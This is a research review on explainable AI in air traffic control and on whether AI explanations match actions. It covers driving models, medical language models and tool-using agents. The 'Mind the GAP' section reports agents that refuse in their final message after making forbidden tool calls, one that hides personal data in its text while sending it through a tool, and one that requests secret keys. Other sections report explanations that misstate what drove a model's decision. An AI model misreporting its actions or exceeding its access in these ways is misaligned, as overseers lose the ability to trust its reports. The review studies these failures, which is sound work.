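Before the main trials, the MAHALO researchers hypothesised, among other things, that explanations would make controllers accept more advice (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021, *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*).

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* reports simulations that Westin, Borst and colleagues ran with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an AI agent that detected conflicts between two aircraft and advised a new heading for one of them.

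The advice matched the controller's own style, matched the group's average style, or followed an optimising algorithm instead. The researchers also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, it showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added text about the chosen solution, including its target separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic scenarios.

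The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, though responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. How well the advice matched the controller's preferences mattered more, although personalised advice wasn't best in every scenario. Separation distance was particularly important. In one Italian scenario, the optimising algorithm's target separation was 7.7 nautical miles. With the fullest explanation, controllers who usually left about that much room typically kept the advised distance, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

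Westin and colleagues think the added detail made it easier for controllers to see when the advice differed from what they would have done. They conclude that transparency should help people make an informed decision, which may mean accepting less advice. That is a better aim than acceptance. In this scenario, however, the advised separation of 7.7 miles was well above the usual 5-mile minimum, so the controllers were adjusting a safe solution to their own preferences rather than catching a danger.

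Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew design guidelines from these trials in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They conclude that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is not much help to controllers, who have to find out whether the system is right. More practically, they advise concentrating explanations on cases where the controller and the system disagree. When time is short, they think showing the separation that the system's advice will produce would be enough.

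### Reliability before reasons

The TAPAS project studied when and how a system should explain itself. Valle, Lema and colleagues report in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* that they tested two prototypes, one for planning traffic flows and one for resolving conflicts, with operational staff from the Spanish air navigation service.

Flow managers work a day ahead and try to keep the number of flights entering a sector within what its controllers can handle. The prototype used a neural network to propose delays for individual flights, and a decision tree trained to imitate that network to explain them. Rudin criticises this kind of second model. The flow managers considered the explanations appropriate. They said that they wouldn't consult all the detail in daily work, but that it might be useful in training and certification. They already rely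 on CASA, an algorithm that allocates delays, and trust it because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

The conflict prototype looked ten minutes ahead and updated its advice every 30 seconds. It listed the aircraft, the time to the conflict, the predicted separation and a ranked set of solutions. Valle and colleagues left out how the system had chosen between the solutions because controllers would have little time to read it. The controllers said they had enough information and wanted to see only one solution by default. They tended to accept an instruction that resolved the conflict even when they disagreed with it.

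In some runs, the prototype malfunctioned while it was issuing instructions itself and the controller was only monitoring. The controllers noticed every time and took over. So trained people can catch a failing system without being told its reasons, at least in a short trial when they are alert. Valle and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part, and they attribute the result to the participants' training. The controllers warned that someone who only monitors for years would lose the skill to step in.

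These results count against the claim that a lack of explanations was the obstacle to automatic air traffic control. Valle and colleagues start from a similar claim, that the lack of explainability limits acceptance, but conclude after the trials that robustness and safety are more critical for conflict resolution, and that users come to trust a system through its performance. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British controllers, also describes trust as something people build from accumulated and shared experience. What controllers will accept is a separate question from what would justify removing them.

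### Time to read and check

A warning ten minutes ahead doesn't give the controller ten minutes to think:

time to read and check = warning time − time to produce the advice − time to instruct the pilot − time for the aircraft to manoeuvre

Suppose the system needs 15 seconds to produce its advice, the radio exchange takes another 15, and the aircraft needs a minute to descend 1,000 feet. A ten-minute warning then leaves eight and a half minutes, but the short-term alert described by SKYbrary gives at most two minutes' warning, which leaves at most 30 seconds.

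*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a radiology trial in which GPT-4 explained its diagnoses step by step, in 189 words on average. Reading that many words takes 47 seconds at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading. A controller would easily have time to read such an explanation in the longer period but not in the shorter one, even without checking it.

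The controller also has other aircraft to watch. The MAHALO scenarios had up to 22 in the sector at once. If advice arrived every two minutes, reading 189 words each time would take up about 39% of the controller's working time, and the controller would spend most of that time not looking at the traffic. The TAPAS team first put its tool on a second screen, then moved it onto the radar screen for this reason. ARTIMATION's experts had up to a minute for each display and no other traffic to manage, and they still complained about the time.

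A shorter explanation solves the problem of reading time. In the invented example, the explanation for Heron 21 is about 30 words long and takes less than ten seconds to read. But checking for aircraft that it leaves out, such as Teal 40, takes as long as it would without the text. In the MAHALO trial, fuller explanations had no significant overall effect on response time, perhaps because controllers absorbed the text quickly or because they didn't read it closely.

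Some newer projects use explanations where there is more time. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, an assistant that takes over only non-critical tasks, gives brief reasons, and leaves conflict resolution to the controller. Another assistant, ISA, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. It gives a text explanation for each change of order, and controllers can ask for more detail in stages (*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts*). These designs suit EASA's timeliness attribute better than a paragraph that arrives during a conflict.

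Clinical trials rarely involve this kind of time pressure. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors spent an average of 519 seconds on each written case with a language model and 565 seconds without one. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit. Explanations that help under these conditions may not help a controller.

### Accepting right advice and wrong advice

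There seems to be no published trial in which controllers received a language model's reasons for conflict instructions, some of them wrong. Work with pilots is also at an early stage. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator and describes an initial evaluation, with professional pilots, of whether its recommendations were relevant. Most of the evidence on overreliance therefore comes from other fields.

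Before today's language models, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answer, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate.

Newer experiments mostly fit this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. Decisions improved slightly overall, only because people followed more of the correct advice.

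Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of fluent text, in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. A third saw only the system's verdicts, another third could also consult a dashboard of charts and figures, and the rest could question a language model that drew on the same evidence as the dashboard.

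When participants started with the right answer and the system was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language model. Yet the language model group rated its explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs.

Both kinds of explanation raised overall accuracy, from 62% to 74% with the dashboard and to 71% with the language model. But anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70%, so the language model group's review added almost nothing to the system's own performance. If controllers behaved the same way, having a person approve each instruction would give airline passengers little protection.

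*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text. High-school graduates received maths, physics and chemistry problems that most of them couldn't solve, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right. Each condition had 25 participants. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures.

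| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

The last column gives the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right. The measured values are close to 1.2, the value for the hypothetical reviewer in the Bayes calculation.

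Palod and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their abstract, which states that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's judgement. People who saw the full chain of thought judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw both sides. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted. Each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the percentages could easily be off by ten points. The results do suggest that a one-sided argument mainly makes people accept answers more often.

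### Doctors and citations

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the reader can look at the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a language-model assistant. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

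Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right ones to wrong ones. When a physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if no cited source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

The physicians had reason to rely on the citations. CORA answered about 93% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated its sources thought the sources supported its answer, and about 66% otherwise. But a usually reliable signal makes people less wary even when it misleads them. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so some other feature of those questions may have contributed. Also, no group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the overall gain can't be credited to the citations.

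### What made explanations useful

Spitzer and colleagues report the most favourable result for step-by-step explanations. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors.

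Their figures on wrong advice don't support this very well. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they saw little or no explanation. Mistakes in the reasoning didn't deter them from following correct diagnoses, which they did 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors and 91% when it didn't. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When the researchers counted only cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

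The format did matter for a third group, which saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists followed it 63% of the time if the justification was sound and 80% of the time if it wasn't. People may be more likely to follow wrong advice from a list of alternatives than from a single line of reasoning, even if the list looks more balanced.

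Explanations are more likely to help people catch errors when checking the explanation is quicker than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 by having an AI system propose routes out of mazes. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the proposed route easy to check. The benefit disappeared when the explanation was hard to follow. This result agrees with Fok and Weld's argument about certificates. It also helps explain the results for exam problems, since following a long derivation in physics is almost as hard as producing one.

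Planning is another task in which checking can be easier than solving. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at evaluating its plans but had little effect on how much they trusted it, which is the combination an engineer would want.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that links to sources can reduce overreliance, but that few people inspect the evidence behind them. One remedy is to give people a reason to doubt the answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model gave reasons against its own answer to users who reported high trust, and reasons in favour to those who reported low trust. Overreliance among the highly trusting users was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% in a group without this adjustment. Each group had only 30 people, and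 the rate remained high. Still, the result runs against EASA's suggestion that users who trust a system may need less detail.

For Heron 21, a model could add a reason against the descent it chose, such as "Teal 40 is at flight level 340 and reaches the crossing point at the same time". The controller could confirm that with one look at the radar. But the model can give this reason only if it has detected Teal 40, in which case it would probably have chosen another level.

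Predicted separation, which controllers kept asking for, doesn't have this weakness. ARTIMATION's preferred display included the smallest distance between the aircraft, the TAPAS controllers named it as one of the few items they needed, and the MAHALO guidelines recommend showing it when time is short. The controller can see at a glance whether the aircraft will stay above the minimum if the instruction is followed, though not why the system chose that instruction. Like a full certificate, the display would have to cover every nearby aircraft to reveal the conflict with Teal 40.

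## Tests of whether actions follow stated reasons in driving, medicine and software agents

A controller who approves an instruction because of its explanation assumes that the aircraft will receive the instruction the explanation describes. But a model could write that Heron 21 should descend and then send a command that turns it left. Researchers have looked for such mismatches mainly in driving models and software agents. In medicine, they have measured which facts in a case changed a model's answer.

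### Agreement and dependence

The simplest test compares the action named in the system's stated reasoning with the action it takes. For a car, an engineer can work out from the planned path whether it slows down or moves left, and measure how often the stated reasoning names the same manoeuvre. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the reasoning affected the path, since a car that planned its path first and then described it accurately would score 100%.

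A second test edits or removes the text, as in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, and measures how far the path moves. Any edit may disturb a model slightly, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of the edit = movement after a change of meaning − movement after a paraphrase

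Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its actions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their strictest definition of faithfulness allows the scene to affect the car's path only through the reasoning text. A car that met that definition could not brake for a cyclist its text failed to mention, so designers have a good safety reason to let the path depend directly on the cameras as well.

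### Training a car to match its words

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a driving model that writes a short causal explanation and then plans about six seconds of driving. A language model writes the explanation from camera images and the car's recent motion, and a second network then generates the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this second network uses the images and motion history as well as the text, so it could in principle generate the path without using the explanation.

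NVIDIA built a training set of 700,000 video segments with explanations of the driver's decisions. Human annotators and AI models wrote the explanations after seeing what the driver did next. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, which kept them from citing events the driver had not yet seen. The model trained on this data learned to drive from people's actions, but it learned to explain those actions from observers' guesses, because nobody asked the drivers for their reasons.

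NVIDIA then trained the model further with three rewards. For the first, another AI model scored each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. The second was for agreement between the explanation and the planned path. A program converted the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "steer left", and gave 1 point if they matched the explanation in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third was for safe paths. The table gives the results for a small version of the model.

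| Rewards used | Explanation score | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Explanation and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Explanation, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its driving system only for good explanations, the explanations improved a lot but the car followed them less often. A developer who trains an air traffic agent to write reasons that reviewers like could get the same result without noticing, unless someone also compares the reasons with the agent's commands.

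The agreement reward fixed most of the mismatch but did not make the car safer. Close encounters rose slightly when NVIDIA added it, and fell substantially only with the safety reward. In the final version, the path still failed to match the text about one time in six, although some of these cases may be explanations that the program couldn't interpret. A model can also earn the same agreement reward either by making the path follow the text or by learning to write text that fits the path it was going to take anyway.

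NVIDIA also compared a version that writes explanations with one trained on the same data to output only paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% with explanations and 17% without, and had close encounters in 3% with explanations and 4% without. NVIDIA calls the drop in close encounters a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one scenario, and the margins of error were 2 to 3 percentage points. The off-road result is stronger, but it could come from training on explanations rather than from writing them while driving, because the two versions differ in both.

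The model also drove a test vehicle through city traffic without human intervention, though NVIDIA does not give the mileage. On the computer used for timing, one cycle took 99 milliseconds, including 70 spent generating the explanation. A passenger could not read and veto a reason that quickly, so the explanation can only help the model drive or help someone who reads the log later.

### Removing the reasons, the cameras and the speedometer

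In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the written reasoning helps the car drive. They built a training set of about 50,000 driving situations with explanations and trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on different parts of it. They then scored each version's three-second plans on 14 types of scenario. The open-loop score compares the plan with what the human driver did. The closed-loop score measures how well the model drives in a simulator where other traffic doesn't react to it.

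| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Everything, without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no camera images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning, but no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Reasoning, but no past or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Reasoning, but no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made no real difference, but removing information about the car's own motion and route made a large one. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't produce the plan.

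The third row of the table weakens this conclusion. A model that couldn't see the road scored as well as one that could, so the test apparently didn't require seeing it. Over three seconds, continuing the car's current motion is usually about right. Reasoning about pedestrians and traffic lights was unlikely to improve the score when seeing them didn't. The study shows that these models learned a shortcut that the usual scores didn't expose, but it provides less evidence about whether reasoning helps when a situation requires it.

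Manalu and colleagues also object that comparing a model trained with reasoning to one trained without it doesn't show whether a given model uses what it writes. Song and colleagues partly answer this with a further experiment, in which they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell only to 92.17. But they reported scores, not how far the paths moved, so the results would not reveal a changed path that scored equally well.

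Their most direct evidence comes from mirroring the recorded past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, while keeping the images the same. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote correct reasons for turning one way and planned a path the other way. A person reading those reasons would have been wrong about where the car was about to go.

### Outside tests of Alpamayo

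Manalu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on published driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The comparison below uses 349 recorded driving events. Each percentage is how far an edit moved the path, divided by how far blanking out the cameras moved it.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
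| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 1% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0% | 3% | 19% |

AutoVLA, a model from another group, followed its stated direction in 89% of cases, and in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes. Yet removing its text changed its path more than changing the decision in the text did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text, but its stated direction predicted its path no better than chance. An engineer who tested only whether the path matched the stated direction would therefore prefer AutoVLA, but would prefer Alpamayo 1.5 after testing only whether the path responded to the text's meaning.

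The chance-level result probably overstates the problem. Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the path ended on, and describe no correction for bends in the road. A car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. NVIDIA's training labels also define a "nudge" as a temporary move, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. The released R1 model had not gone through the reward training that raised agreement in NVIDIA's own test, but Alpamayo 1.5 had, and it did no better.

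Even for Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the stated decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a car should give more weight to its cameras than to an altered sentence. But a reader learns less about the path from the text when the text has less effect on it.

In another experiment, the researchers took the object that the model had named as its reason and erased it from the images. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the object, which suggests that the text describes what is in the images. The path didn't always change, however. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

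Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, found a similarly loose link between explanations and driving paths. On 200 samples, an annotator compared the explanations Alpamayo models gave before and after reward training. The paths often became more accurate even when the explanations did not improve or got worse. They then trained a model against a critic that checks each link from the scene to the description, the justification, the decision and the path. This raised their faithfulness score by only 4% over training for agreement alone. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check while computing its path some other way.

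Written reasons don't seem necessary for good driving in simulation. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only model that outscored both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. The model has 68 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Alpamayo 1.5.

### Which facts changed a medical answer

A medical model can recommend exactly the treatment that its explanation supports and still misreport which facts led it there. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured this on 30 questions from medical licensing exams. Unlike a hint test, their method plants nothing in the question. It takes the facts already there and estimates how much each one matters:

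1. A second language model lists the distinct facts, or "concepts", in the question, such as the patient's vital signs.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept removed.
3. The tested model answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The researchers calculate how much removing the concept changed the distribution of answers. This is the concept's real effect.
5. They count how often the explanations present the concept as an influence. This is its claimed effect.

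The measure of real effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the answers don't change. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p before the removal, and q and 1 − q after it, the formula is

real effect = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If a model chose one answer 90% of the time before the removal and 60% after it, the effect would be about 0.31. Faithfulness is the correlation between real and claimed effects across the concepts in a question, with 1 meaning they rise and fall together exactly and 0 meaning they are unrelated. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, the researchers pooled information across questions with a statistical model.

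One question asks the model to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. She is alert when she reaches hospital, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, her mental state on arrival had the largest real effect of any concept, 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Every explanation cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The correlation for this question was −0.27.

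Across all 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) that the ranking means little. All three models are now old.

The method can wrongly classify a faithful explanation as unfaithful. If two facts support the same conclusion, removing only one may not change the model's answer, even though the model used both. A collapse and low blood pressure could easily be such a pair. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on related concepts, and suggest removing several at once.

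Still, the cheerleader's case shows how the kind of review American device law expects could fail. A doctor checking the basis of the recommendation would look at the vital signs and find them correct. The 2026 trials with radiologists and dermatologists don't address this problem, because they measured how explanations changed doctors' decisions, not which facts had changed the model's.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

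The comparison is clearer for software agents, because every action is a recorded tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and tried to persuade them to retrieve data they should not access. They counted a "GAP" when a model refused the request in its final message but had also made a forbidden tool call.

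GPT-5.2 showed this contradiction in 21% of runs under neutral standing instructions, 7% when the instructions stressed safety, and 28% when they encouraged tool use. The rates for the other five models stayed between 1% and 9% under every set of instructions. Across all six models, the contradiction still occurred in 219 runs, or about 5%, under the safety instructions.

Those rates include runs in which the model never refused, so they don't measure how often a refusal was true. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one in 7% of the runs in which it refused.

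Some of these contradictions are less serious than they sound, because the researchers scored the message the model wrote after its last tool call. A model might open a file, see that it contains patients' records, and then decline to pass them on. Its refusal would be sincere, but anyone who read only that message could wrongly conclude that it had never opened the file. In some GPT-5.2 runs, however, the text replaced personal details with "[REDACTED]" while the tool request contained the real ones.

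A separate, exploratory keyword search counted unsafe runs in which a model named a risk and then went ahead. It flagged 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, but nobody checked how reliable the search was. Claude had the fewest unsafe runs, largely because it often made no tool calls. In one example, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it should not help to bypass security. It then requested four secret passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether to release them.

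That reasoning may well have been faithful. It includes the mistaken assumption that led to the request, so an engineer could learn from it. But a supervisor who stopped reading at the promise not to bypass security would have approved the run. A separate program prevented harm in this case by checking each request against a set of rules and blocking this one, without considering the model's reasons.

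### Real use and lessons for air traffic

None of these figures comes from a system in service. The driving results come from recorded drives and simulators, apart from NVIDIA's short account of its road test. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the Claude models have been commercial products, but researchers tested them on exam questions and simulated tools. Alpamayo may be closer to use on the road. 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, a Chinese news item, reports that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026 under a licence that allows carmakers to deploy it commercially. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) discusses running such models on the computers a car can carry. Useful field data would include how often a model's stated reasoning and its path disagreed, and whether disagreements were more common before accidents.

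Whether an action matches the stated plan is easier to check in air traffic control than in driving. "Descend to flight level 340" corresponds to one command, so a program can compare the two exactly and hold back a command that differs. In the three-agent version of the Delft system, this check would catch commands from the executor that differ from the planner's instructions. It would not have caught the plan that sent FLIGHT2 and FLIGHT4 to 36,200 feet, because the commands could have matched that plan.

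Designers could also let the executor see only the plan, so that the traffic could affect the command only through the plan's text. This comes close to Foutter and colleagues' strict condition, and would be less of a handicap than in a car, because a sentence can fully specify a change of level but not a path through a busy street. The plan would then be a real cause of the command, but the planner might still have picked Heron 21 because of its place on the list.

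Engineers who test an air traffic agent by deleting its reasoning should first delete the traffic data and confirm that its performance collapses. Otherwise their test may have the same flaw as the driving test in which the car drove just as well without cameras. The Delft conflicts are better suited to this check because the aircraft collide if nobody acts. But the agent could still pass without using the aircraft's positions if telling the first aircraft listed to descend happened to resolve most of the test conflicts.

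Matton and colleagues' method could measure that kind of bias. Suppose engineers run the Heron 21 conflict 50 times with the list in each order. If reversing the order changes which aircraft descends in 30 of the 50 runs, and no explanation mentions the order, then the order has a large real effect but a claimed effect of zero. The method might miss this bias, however, because it relies on a language model to choose which concepts to test. The model would probably choose positions, levels and speeds, but it might omit the order of the rows because that is not a fact about the traffic.

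## Verification of decisions and of written reasoning

If an agent gives bad instructions because it picks aircraft by their place on a list, engineers can stop those instructions even if they never discover the cause. A short calculation using two aircraft's positions and movements can determine whether a turn keeps them apart, without any account of how the model chose the turn.

### The closest-approach calculation

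Let r be the position of one aircraft relative to another, and v its relative velocity. If neither aircraft changes course or speed, their relative position after time t is r + vt. The distance between them is smallest when

t = −(r·v) ÷ |v|²

and at that moment it is

d = |r + vt|

The dot product r·v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart, and if v is zero, the distance never changes. In both cases, the distance to check is the present one. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, use the same formulas with the sign of v reversed. They count a conflict when d is below the minimum and the breach would begin within a set look-ahead time.

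Suppose aircraft A flies east at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B starts 20 miles east and 20 miles south of A, at the same level, and flies north at 480 knots. Then r = (20, −20) and v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). So r·v = −320 and |v|² = 128, which gives t = 2.5 minutes and d = 0. The aircraft will collide, and loss of separation begins about 27 seconds before the collision.

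| Instruction to A | v (miles per minute) | Closest approach after | Closest distance | 5-mile minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−8, 8) | 2.5 minutes | 0 miles | Fails |
| Turn right 10 degrees now | (−7.88, 9.39) | 2.3 minutes | 2.5 miles | Fails |
| Turn right 30 degrees now | (−6.93, 12) | 2.0 minutes | 7.3 miles | Passes |
| Turn right 30 degrees in one minute | (−6.93, 12) after the turn | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 miles | Fails |

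The values in the table do not depend on the text attached to these instructions. The distances would be the same even if a model wrote a persuasive paragraph for the 10-degree turn and gave no reasons for the 30-degree turn.

The last row shows that a passed check stays valid only for a limited time. The 30-degree turn works only if A begins it within about 47 seconds, and the model's deliberation, the check, the radio call and the pilot's reaction must all fit within that time.

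The formulas assume that A turns instantly and that both aircraft then fly straight until their closest approach. *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes an en-route planner that relaxes the second assumption. Its routes consist of straight segments, so the calculated closest approach may fall after one aircraft has turned onto its next segment. The planner therefore compares only the parts of two segments that the aircraft fly at the same time, and stops the calculation when either aircraft reaches the end of its segment.

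In a sector with 22 aircraft, a program can test a new heading for aircraft A against the other 21 in far less than a second.

### A solver proposes and the model chooses

One way to use this calculation is to show the model only options that have already passed it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) argue that conventional solvers optimise a fixed formula while controllers' preferences keep changing. In their design, a solver produces the solutions, controllers write their preferences as rules in ordinary language, and a language model filters and sorts the solutions by those rules. The model succeeded in most cases on an artificial set of rules and solutions.

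"Most cases" would be a poor result for a system that issues its own commands. That result matters less here because a bad ranking still gives the controller a safe solution, even if it's one they don't like. The model can still do some harm by removing every option, or by taking so long that the options are no longer safe. If it spent a minute ranking solutions to the conflict between A and B, the 30-degree turn would become unsafe.

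The company MSBAI applies a similar division of labour more widely. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which trained models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physical calculation determines the final decision. They hold that language models should not be used to automate consequential safety decisions, but can help people state what they want and review evidence. An auditor of their system reads the log of rule decisions and calculations, not a model's stated reasoning.

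Grosvenor and colleagues mostly measured the system's usefulness. In airflow simulations of aircraft shapes new to the system, 74 of 100 single attempts reached a stable solution, compared with under 1% without the workflow. In the test closest to air traffic control, which estimated the risk of close approaches between objects in orbit, a trained model working under a validated orbit calculation scored best of five methods, ahead of fine-tuned language models. The researchers work for the company that built the system. None of these results measures how often the rules engine lets a dangerous action through.

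The FAA has kept a similar boundary. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, it introduced an AI-based airspace management system in September 2026 that supplements existing systems, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

### A simple controller that takes over

Another design, called a Simplex architecture, lets the capable but unproven system act and takes control away from it when a check fails. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the idea as separating capability from authority. The safe controller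 doesn't have to perform as well, but it must have been verified for a defined range of conditions.

The monitor doesn't need access to the internals of the controller it supervises. *ADMITBench* (2026) points to a version called Black-Box Simplex, made for controllers whose internals are unavailable. An air navigation provider that rents a closed model has no access to the model's internals.

*ConDR* (2026) tests such an override in simulation. A basic controller, which in most tests just flew straight on, kept control until a filter estimated that the situation was dangerous and took over to avoid a collision. Without a filter, between 8.5% and 26.5% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the vehicles and starting positions. The best of the filters compared eliminated collisions in some tests. On a simulated quadrotor, it intervened in only 1.4% of time steps. However, the filter relied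 on a trained neural network to estimate danger, so the filter itself needs safety assurance.

The simplest fallback for many machines is to stop, which an aircraft in flight can't do. A fallback for aircraft A might be to descend 1,000 feet. If the radio exchange takes 15 seconds and the descent takes a minute, the monitor has to order the descent within about 48 seconds for it to finish before the aircraft come within 5 miles of each other. If the monitor waited until the conflict was urgent, the descent would start too late. Engineers therefore have to check, before allowing an instruction, that the fallback will still be possible afterwards.

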